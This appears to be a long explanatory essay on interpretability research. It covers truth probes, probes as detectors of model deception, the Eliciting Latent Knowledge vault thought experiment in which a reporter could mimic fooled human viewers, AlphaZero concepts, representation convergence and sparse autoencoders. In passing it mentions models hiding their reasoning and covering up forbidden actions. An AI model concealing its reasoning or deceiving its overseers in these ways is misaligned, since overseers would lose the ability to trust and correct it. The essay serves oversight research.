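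In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann, the two philosophers who later proposed the four requirements for a truth representation, objected that an earlier kind of truth probe failed on sentences containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark found a likely cause. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was almost perpendicular to the one that separated their negations. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" partly learns this association. When the researchers trained a probe on both forms, the association cancelled out, and the probe also did better on negated sentences about Spanish words.

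Larger scale also helped. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so a probe trained on the first kind would have labeled true statements of the second kind false, and false ones true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface properties of a text and larger ones represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth. If that trend continues, today's far larger models should be easier to probe, but the LLaMA-2 results are not enough to show whether it does.

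The probes also measured more than how plausible a text is. Among negated statements about cities, the true ones tended to be less probable according to the largest model (the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63). This is because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on collections like this one.

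### Changing what the model treats as true

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark took false statements about Spanish words, added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the sentence, and measured how much more readily the model labelled them TRUE. They expressed the result as a share of the full distance:

effect = (gap after the change − gap for false statements) / (gap for true statements − gap for false statements)

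The "gap" is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. If the gap were −0.8 for false statements, +0.8 for true ones and +0.56 for false ones after the change, the effect would be 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that, after the change, the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of averages was trained on statements about cities and their negations. Adding this direction to false statements made the model call them true, with an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements made the model call them false, with an effect of 0.97. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, though the two probes were similarly accurate on the Spanish statements.

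The gap between a probe's accuracy and its direction's effect on the model was even larger for the number comparisons. The logistic probe trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" was more than 95% accurate on the Spanish statements, which by itself would suggest an excellent truth direction, yet adding that direction moved the 13-billion-parameter model only 7% of the way from FALSE to TRUE.

The difference of averages between likely and unlikely text is a poor guide to truth, but adding it still had an effect of 0.70. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, which may explain part of this effect. Marks and Tegmark leave the full explanation open. They also concede Levinstein and Herrmann's other main objection, that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief.

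### Facts and other people's beliefs

Telling truth apart from belief requires cases in which the two conflict. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) studies such cases with the help of an AI system of the same name that plans and runs experiments on other models. A typical prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asks either where the final really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. Models sometimes give James's answer as the fact, and sometimes give the fact as James's answer. The paper reports these mistakes across six model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude.

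They looked for the cause in Pythia, a family of small research models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. In the billion-parameter version, different attention heads (each attention step has several) mattered for questions about the facts and questions about what James believes. Switching off random heads had little effect, but switching off one head in the fourth layer cut accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%, presumably because the model now repeated whatever the prompt had said about him.

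The model was already good at reporting James's belief after 2,000 training steps, but its ability to stick to the fact despite his opinion developed gradually over the rest of the 143,000 steps. Reporting the belief only requires copying a place name from the prompt, so it may be easier.

The researchers used these findings to reduce the errors. A small probe identified the type of question from the model's activations, and the system then amplified the matching heads. The net gain was 15.3% in a model with 410 million parameters, 8.8% in one with 1 billion and 3.5% in one with 2.8 billion. Stating the type of question in the prompt instead produced a gain of at most 3.1%.

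This is partly encouraging for truth probes. If a model handles facts and attributed beliefs with separate components, a probe may be able to read one without the other. But the evidence for separate components comes from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and the gain shrank as the models grew. For GPT, Gemini and Claude, the experiments show only that the models sometimes mix up facts and attributed beliefs. If a probe reads "Los Angeles" as true in such a model, the probe may be working correctly and the model may be representing someone's belief as a fact.

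### Bananas and the idea of a single store

A model may handle the same fact in more than one way. In early 2026, The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* described an experiment at Anthropic, drawing on remarks by the company's researcher Josh Batson in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue. It reported that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another but has no real preference between them.

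The Decoder gives neither the version of Claude nor the method, so it is hard to tell how complete the separation is. However, Batson and his colleagues have published a detailed account of a related mechanism in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered it three dates. They found features that mark an option as the correct answer, and attention heads that detect this mark when the model chooses. When they weakened the mark on 1945 and added it to a wrong date, the model's choice changed. The features that mark the correct answer depend on others that represent 1945 as the end of the war, so in this case judging an answer and knowing the fact are separate but connected steps.

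A truth probe may find a direction that a model uses only to check claims. In Marks and Tegmark's interventions, the model's only task was to label statements TRUE or FALSE. They changed its label for a translation, but this doesn't show whether the model would also have translated the word differently. If models use separate mechanisms to check claims and to use facts, an intervention could change the first without affecting the second. A model might then label "Bananas are yellow" false but still describe yellow bananas in a story. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the direction on tasks that use the fact without asking about it, such as giving advice about the umbrella in Herrmann and Levinstein's example.

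Batson's comparison with a book goes further than this evidence supports. The sentences on different pages of a book do not affect one another, whereas a model's internal states drive its answers, and some truth directions carry over from statements about numbers to statements about Spanish. Two mechanisms that learned from the same text will also agree most of the time. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that nobody should assume a model has a single internal record of what is true, which one probe could read and every answer would depend on. Researchers need to measure how close each model comes to having such a record.

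### From truth to deception

Much of the interest in truth probes comes from the hope that they can detect when a model is lying. Burns and colleagues give the example of AI agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by misleading one another. Such agents might learn to lie in ways that are hard to notice from outside, yet still represent internally that they are lying.

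The need for such probes has grown more urgent. Developers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes down before it answers. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less revealing than its predecessor's. It also describes investigations into models that tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was thinking when it acted.

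A truth probe is only part of a lie detector. It can flag a sentence that the model writes and represents internally as false, but many such sentences occur in fiction and role-play, where they aren't lies. It will also miss deception that uses only true sentences, such as a progress report that leaves out the failed tests. Researchers may therefore prefer to train a probe on examples of deception. The easiest way to get these is to instruct a model to answer wrongly, but Marks and Tegmark class this as compliance, distinct from both truth and deception. A probe trained on such examples may learn to detect obedience to an odd request instead of deception.

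Neither they nor Burns and colleagues tested their probes on a model that was deceiving anyone of its own accord, so the accuracies above don't measure how well the probes detect lies. Astral Codex Ten reports that more complex methods of mapping a model's features have generally done no better at this task than simpler ones.

Any such probe would also have to be extremely accurate to monitor a model in everyday use. Suppose 100 replies in a million are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. It would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. The probe could still help investigators choose which replies to examine more closely, or investigate a single incident where there is already good reason for suspicion.

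### What a successful probe tells people

A probe that passes these tests gives people the second grade of understanding, a reading of one internal state. They can have it soon after training, because computing a difference of averages takes little more than running thousands of short sentences through the finished model, and contrast-consistent search sometimes worked with a single pair. Testing the direction on other subjects, negations and mistaken speakers takes more work.

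Interventions provide a small part of the third grade, because they let researchers predict that pushing the activation in a given direction will make the model label a statement true. They do not explain how the model reached its original answer, or which of its other answers depend on it.

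## Translating between a model's concepts and human ones

People train a truth probe on statements they can already judge, but they most want its readings on statements they cannot. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined what could go wrong when moving from the first kind of statement to the second in *Eliciting latent knowledge: How to tell if your eyes deceive you*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. "Latent knowledge" means facts that a model uses to make its predictions but does not state.

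### The vault, the diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for a person to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, is a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to a person.

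In some of those sequences, the footage looks good because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. A person judging by the footage would approve such a plan. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have computed that the tampering would happen. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to extract this information by adding a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes where they are not.

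Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's representation of what is happening into human terms. A human simulator uses the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person watching would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can a person tell? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
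|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

People can supply correct labels only for the first three rows, where both reporters have a perfect score. Both also give consistent answers, so a method that looks for consistency, such as contrast-consistent search, could find either. If people mislabel some examples, training will favour the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

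Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a training method that works in the worst case, because one that depends on people being able to outthink the system may fail soon after the system overtakes them. They therefore play a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where it fails. A counterexample shows that a method could fail, but not how often it would, and they don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator.

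### Two remedies and their counterexamples

One remedy is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool others watching the footage, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

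The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better viewer, one who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter answers correctly whenever the predictor has detected the operator's trick, so it scores as well as the direct translator. But it still uses only human knowledge, so it would miss an attack that relied on some effect in the camera's transistors that no human understands. AI assistants could help people learn more before they label the scenes, but discovering regularities by training a network may take fewer resources than any process that also explains them to people.

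Another remedy changes the training objective. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas a direct translator only needs a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. Training could therefore minimise

errors + λ × complexity

where λ sets how heavily complexity counts. Both reporters make no errors on the training scenes, so the simpler one wins.

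A penalty on description length can fail because the human model has a fixed size, while the dictionary grows with the predictor. Suppose the human model takes 1,000 units to write down. If a small predictor needs a dictionary of 200 units, the penalty favors the direct translator. But a predictor that tracks individual atoms might need 5,000 units to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a room, and the same penalty would then favor the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu thought a penalty on computing time was more promising, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, but they could not show that it would always favor the direct translator.

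### When the concepts do not match

The breaker's reply to the second remedy depends on a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and human ones. *ARC's first technical report*, an announcement from the Alignment Research Center, describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

Some mismatches are harmless. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, while the predictor records what is at every point in space. Translating is then a simple matter of finding the point where the diamond is and checking which of the three places contains it. A predictor might also work at a higher level than people do, for example by forecasting a society's future from principles that don't mention any individual's beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's internal structure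 doesn't look to a human like concepts at all. They point out that researchers can recognise some of the computations inside large language models but can't recognise many others.

When a model's concepts and human ones divide the world differently, there may be no exact translation between them. Suppose the vault's machinery accidentally splits the diamond into two stones that both stay in the room. People would disagree about whether "the diamond" is still there, so no translator could match a single human concept. The report sets such cases aside and requires only correct answers to straightforward questions in clear cases, such as when a thief has taken the diamond to another country. An inexact translation may be good enough to answer those questions.

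Even a strange predictor's concepts might not take very long to translate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the program. Without their help, humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules. But people might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to people and furniture, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. This is speculation, and a few years is longer than most language models stay in use.

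### An interpretation that always agrees with the teacher

A reporter could translate faithfully in a technical sense and still be useless. In logic, a set of sentences is true under some interpretation if its words can be assigned to things in a way that makes every sentence true. This condition is weak, since Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic meets it. If a teacher's answers are the only feedback, training may produce a reporter that interprets the predictor's states in a way that makes all those answers "true", perhaps by assigning "diamond" to the states that the predictor uses to represent eggs.

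The linear probes of the previous section show how easily this can happen. Suppose researchers record 1,000 scenes, each as an activation of 4,000 numbers, and label each scene yes or no. Unless the activations line up in some special way, some direction and cut-off will separate the two groups perfectly, whatever the labels are, even if they were chosen by tossing a coin. Perfect agreement with the teacher on those scenes is therefore no evidence that the direction has anything to do with diamonds.

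Testing on held-back scenes partly answers this objection, because a direction fitted to coin tosses will fail on them. But it won't detect an interpretation that follows the teacher's beliefs, because people label those scenes too.

A better answer is to make the interpretation fit how the predictor works. If a state really represents the diamond, changing it should change the predicted footage of the pedestal but not unrelated predictions, such as those about breakfast. Researchers could train a reporter on the judgments of interpretability experts who study such effects. They could also follow each internal concept from the point in training when it first appears. The reporter would learn any mistakes that the experts make consistently, and the experts would first need to be able to explain much more of a network than they can now.

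The reporter, which reads the predictor's internal states, only needs to convey what the predictor treats as true. This is easier than always giving people true answers about the vault, which would require being right even where the predictor is wrong and so would amount to doing science. Both tasks still require finding the intended interpretation.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

These arguments show what could go wrong if a machine's concepts differ from human ones, but not how much they differ in practice. Chess is a good test case because people have written down their chess concepts over centuries and machines now play far better than any human. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. A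 machine's concepts can evidently overlap a good deal with human ones even when it learns without human data.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts outside the overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones, and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers recorded the network's activations along the continuation that the search preferred and along several that it rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored higher at each step of the preferred continuation than at the corresponding step of the rejected ones. When AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the comparison. Among the directions that met these conditions, they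 chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero.

This produced many candidate concepts, most of which the researchers discarded. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they began with positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier copy of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the rest, the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

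To filter for novelty, the last step, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than an equal number of human ones, at every number of directions. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. It measures what is missing from AlphaZero's representation of human games, which may differ from what is missing from grandmasters' thinking.

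Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any verbal explanation or label. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Additional puzzles solved |
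|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 1 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 7 of 16.)

Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With two concepts getting worse and three staying the same, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

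It is less clear what the grandmasters learned, because the human study had no equivalent of the AI comparison group that trained on random positions. The players may have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual, although Schut and colleagues think that players of this strength already do so. The puzzles in the second test may also have been easier than those in the first. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

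One example shows how unusual AlphaZero's ideas can be. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move by the opponent, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The sacrifice would lose without the pawn move, so it depended on a detour that seems to waste time. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

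Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The player seems to have learned to use a concept that nobody can name. This case is hard to place among the grades of understanding, because the player can sometimes predict AlphaZero's choice but can't name the concept or explain the mechanism behind the choice. The researchers suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, since describing it in existing words will make it sound like a familiar idea. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people coin such words for the concepts of AI models. A word would make a concept easier to discuss, but people would still have to learn when it applies, as the grandmasters did from examples.

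There is some evidence that another chess network's concepts diverge more from human ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in deeper ones, whose representations the paper describes as alien. However, the deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form that nobody has tried yet. Othello-GPT's board also seemed hard to read until researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours".

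### The case for convergence

Some researchers expect human and machine concepts to match quite well. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts. For instance, anyone predicting where a thrown stone will land does better to track the stone as one object than to track its atoms.

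*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related claim that is easier to measure. It proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are different shadows of the same world.

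To test this, they gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each item they listed its k nearest neighbours in both models and calculated

score = number of neighbours in common / k

averaged over all the items. Suppose that a vision model places a picture of a lighthouse closest to pictures of a harbour, a cliff and a chimney. If a language model places the lighthouse's caption closest to the captions for the harbour, the cliff and a lamp, the score for that item is 2/3. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the higher its score with vision models tended to be. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were also more alike.

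They explain this by arguing that each additional task rules out some representations that were good enough for the earlier ones, and that a larger network is more likely to be able to reach one of those that remain. They also note that systems with different senses may never have identical representations, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Many measures compare the overall shape of two representations. If each representation has d numbers for each of n items, even two unrelated representations will get a score that grows roughly with d/n, so wider networks look more alike. Depth has a similar effect because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report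 the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeating the comparison many times. They counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. After this correction, the trend towards a common overall shape largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items are neighbours, though not on how far apart the neighbours are. The researchers named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student. With k neighbours and n items, chance agreement on the neighbour score is only k/(n − 1), whatever the network's width. For ten neighbours and 1,001 items, that is 1%.

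Others doubt that similarity between models shows that they model reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, and calls for testing what a representation is used to do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but objects that the "statistical model of reality" in the original claim is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. These criticisms don't refute the measured agreement, but they weaken the inference that a concept must be correct because many models share it. This matters even more for language models that learned from the same human writing.

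The direct evidence also concerns static items such as pictures and captions, whereas the diamond example is about what happens after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in that area as largely unexplored.

### When the system knows more than its examiners

If models' representations converge on the structure of the world, and human concepts already capture much of that structure, the concepts of better models should be easier to translate into human ones. A reporter that works where people can check it should then also work where they can't. Truth directions became more consistent in the larger LLaMA-2 models, which fits this prediction.

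But Huh and colleagues also remark that all strong models are alike, while each weak model is weak in its own way. In a field where AI systems far surpass people, humans are the weak model, so the hypothesis would predict that the strongest systems come to resemble one another more than they resemble us. One such system might help people translate another's concepts, but people would have to trust its translations.

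The weaker claim of Gröger and colleagues suggests that translations will work best for familiar things, which have many neighbours in common. A camera attack that no human has thought of has no labelled neighbours, so agreement on ordinary cases gives little reason to trust the translation for that attack.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu think models may become harder to understand as they reach and pass human abilities. If so, people would have little warning, because a human simulator would pass every test they could grade and err only in cases like the last row of the vault table.

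The chess study supports the more hopeful possibility that people can learn a system's concepts a few at a time, though this takes more work. But the study relied on some of the world's best players and on a game where AlphaZero was indisputably better than any human. Few other subjects have such a clear measure of who is right.

Researchers can imitate the problem on a small scale by having people who see only part of the evidence label the training scenes. They can then compare the reporter's answers with those of people who see all of it. A reporter that repeats the first group's mistakes is a human simulator. One that avoids them may be a direct translator or may be simulating the second group.

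## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the dispute over readable neurons

To match a model's concepts with human ones, people first have to find the parts of the model that hold its concepts. Neurons are the obvious place to look, because they are available as soon as training ends and a researcher can collect the texts or pictures that make each one fire most strongly. From about 2020, however, many researchers came to believe that most single neurons were unreadable and began training additional networks to find more readable units. In October 2026, one of the people who had spread that belief announced that it was mistaken.

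The best-known unreadable neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual description, that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees it fire can't tell whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle. Language models seemed to have the same problem. In 2023, Anthropic researchers described a neuron in a small model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

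### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition offers a reason why a network would have such neurons. Suppose a layer has only two numbers but the network represents three features there. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking a weighted sum along its direction. If only feature 1 is active, the activation is (1, 0). The reading for feature 1 is then 1, and the readings for the other two are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A neuron that turns negative results into zero removes these false readings, but errors arise when features occur together.

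| Active features | Activation | Raw readings of 1, 2 and 3 | Readings after the cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, each reads only half of what it should, and with all three active they cancel out completely. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when any feature is active, there is only about a 1% chance that another is too. If each is active half the time, that chance is 57%. Most features of text are rare. Few passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and very few of those also concern Korean grammar, so a network could overlap the two with little interference. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained tiny networks on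 artificial data and found that the networks arranged rare features in triangles and pentagons.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the pentagon with five concepts stored in two neurons, where activating "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". A layer with thousands of numbers has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, so any two can interfere with each other much less than in the toy cases.

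Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one explanation of it. The LessWrong forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating them as the same, because a neuron can be polysemantic even when the network has enough dimensions to give every feature its own perpendicular direction. Suppose a network with two neurons stores "dog" along (0.6, 0.8) and "car" along (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons react to both features, but the directions are exactly perpendicular (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0), so neither feature affects the reading of the other. A researcher could separate the features, which look mixed in each neuron, by rotating the axes to line up with these directions.

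### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, reading them requires a list of those directions, and nobody has one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to learn the list from the first network's activations. It rewrites each activation x as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary,

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where each d is a direction of length 1 and each f is zero or positive. The dictionary has many more entries than x has numbers. Training adjusts the entries, and the rule for choosing the weights, to minimise

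‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, so that the sum for any one activation has few entries. The setting λ determines how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to keep the sum short. Other versions fix the number of active entries directly.

Even in the triangle example, the sparsity penalty can give a slightly wrong reconstruction a lower loss than an exact one. Suppose λ = 0.1, the dictionary contains the three correct directions, and the activation is (1, 0). A weight of 1 on the first entry reproduces the activation exactly, for a total loss of 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. A weight of 0.95 leaves a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025 but lowers the penalty to 0.095, so the total falls to 0.0975.

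The objective can also favour the wrong dictionary. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the correct description uses two entries with weight 1, for a penalty of 0.2. An extra entry in the direction (0.5, 0.87) would describe the same activation with a single weight of 1, for a penalty of 0.1. If two features often occur together, a dictionary with a separate entry for the pair may score better. Like the penalty in contrast-consistent search, this objective does not measure what researchers want to find. They hope that the shortest description is also the one the network uses.

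### Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

The method's most famous result came in May 2024, when Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model it had released in March. The researchers trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token.

Many entries had a recognisable subject, such as errors in computer code, flattery, or descriptions of deceit. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English and several other languages, and also in photographs, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed this entry's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Such interventions showed that at least some entries affected what the model wrote.

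Researchers had thus named parts of a commercial model less than three months after its release, much sooner than anyone had managed before. But the dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every borough of London, while the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's entries never became active. An entry for deceit in a text also does not by itself show that the model is deceiving someone.

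### What weakened confidence in the dictionaries

The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. The effect of such omissions on a model's behaviour matters more than their size. In 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When its researchers replaced the model's own activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary missed most of what GPT-4 had gained from the other nine tenths.

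The dictionaries also differ from one run to the next. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained several on the same activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. When the dictionaries had 131,000 entries, two runs shared only about 30% of their features. If these features were the model's own units, both runs should have found the same ones. The features that do recur may still be real, and two dictionaries can divide the same activations differently without either being false. But a researcher who finds no entry for deception in one dictionary can't conclude that the model has no such feature.

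Sparse autoencoders produced features even in untrained transformers, whose parameters still had their random starting values, and these features scored about as well on common automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained transformers. One suggested reason is that text itself mixes many rare features, and a random network largely preserves the mixture. A feature that fires on the word "bridge" may therefore show only that the input contained the word. Some features of trained models clearly do come from training, but the usual average scores do not distinguish them from features that only reflect the input.

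Researchers also compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks. AxBench, a test that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well a method can detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. On two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, a difference-of-averages probe, the kind Marks and Tegmark used for truth, ranked a text containing the concept above one without it 94% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did so about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On steering, scored from 0 to 2, sparse autoencoders averaged 0.17, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89.

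Part of the problem was choosing the right entry. AxBench relied on automatically written labels. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the entry instead, detection rose to about 92%, but this requires the same kind of labelled examples that a probe needs. The steering result is also in dispute. The title of a 2026 reply to AxBench claims that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines".

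In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported its own disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes on the activations were almost perfect, even on kinds of request that had not appeared in training. The best single dictionary entry could not fit even the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 entries fitted them but did clearly worse than the linear probes on new kinds of request. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

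This comparison favors the probe, since the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labels for it. A dictionary should be most useful when researchers lack that knowledge and those labels. The comparison still matters for reading truth, because a plain probe also takes less computing power and data. A probe based on a difference of averages needs a few thousand sentences. Producing Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations.

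Another objection, from the American interpretability company Goodfire, is that models often represent concepts as curved surfaces, while sparse autoencoders look only for straight directions. For instance, the days of the week form a cycle, and a model may place them around a circle. A sparse autoencoder could then list the seven days separately without showing how they are connected.

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind released a second collection, for its Gemma 3 models, at the end of 2025. The features that Kamath and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a related kind of dictionary called a transcoder, which imitates a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. In late 2026, Shone and Dunlap wrote in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most interpretability tools still rely on learned features, on directions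 in the residual stream or on separate models that describe activations, and that few rely on neurons. Dictionaries remain useful for suggesting what might be inside a model, as long as researchers test the suggestions by other means.

### Neurons with two poles

The case for going back to neurons began before the October essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the multilayer perceptrons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. They used this to trace computations through neurons without training a second network. Two of them had also worked on AxBench.

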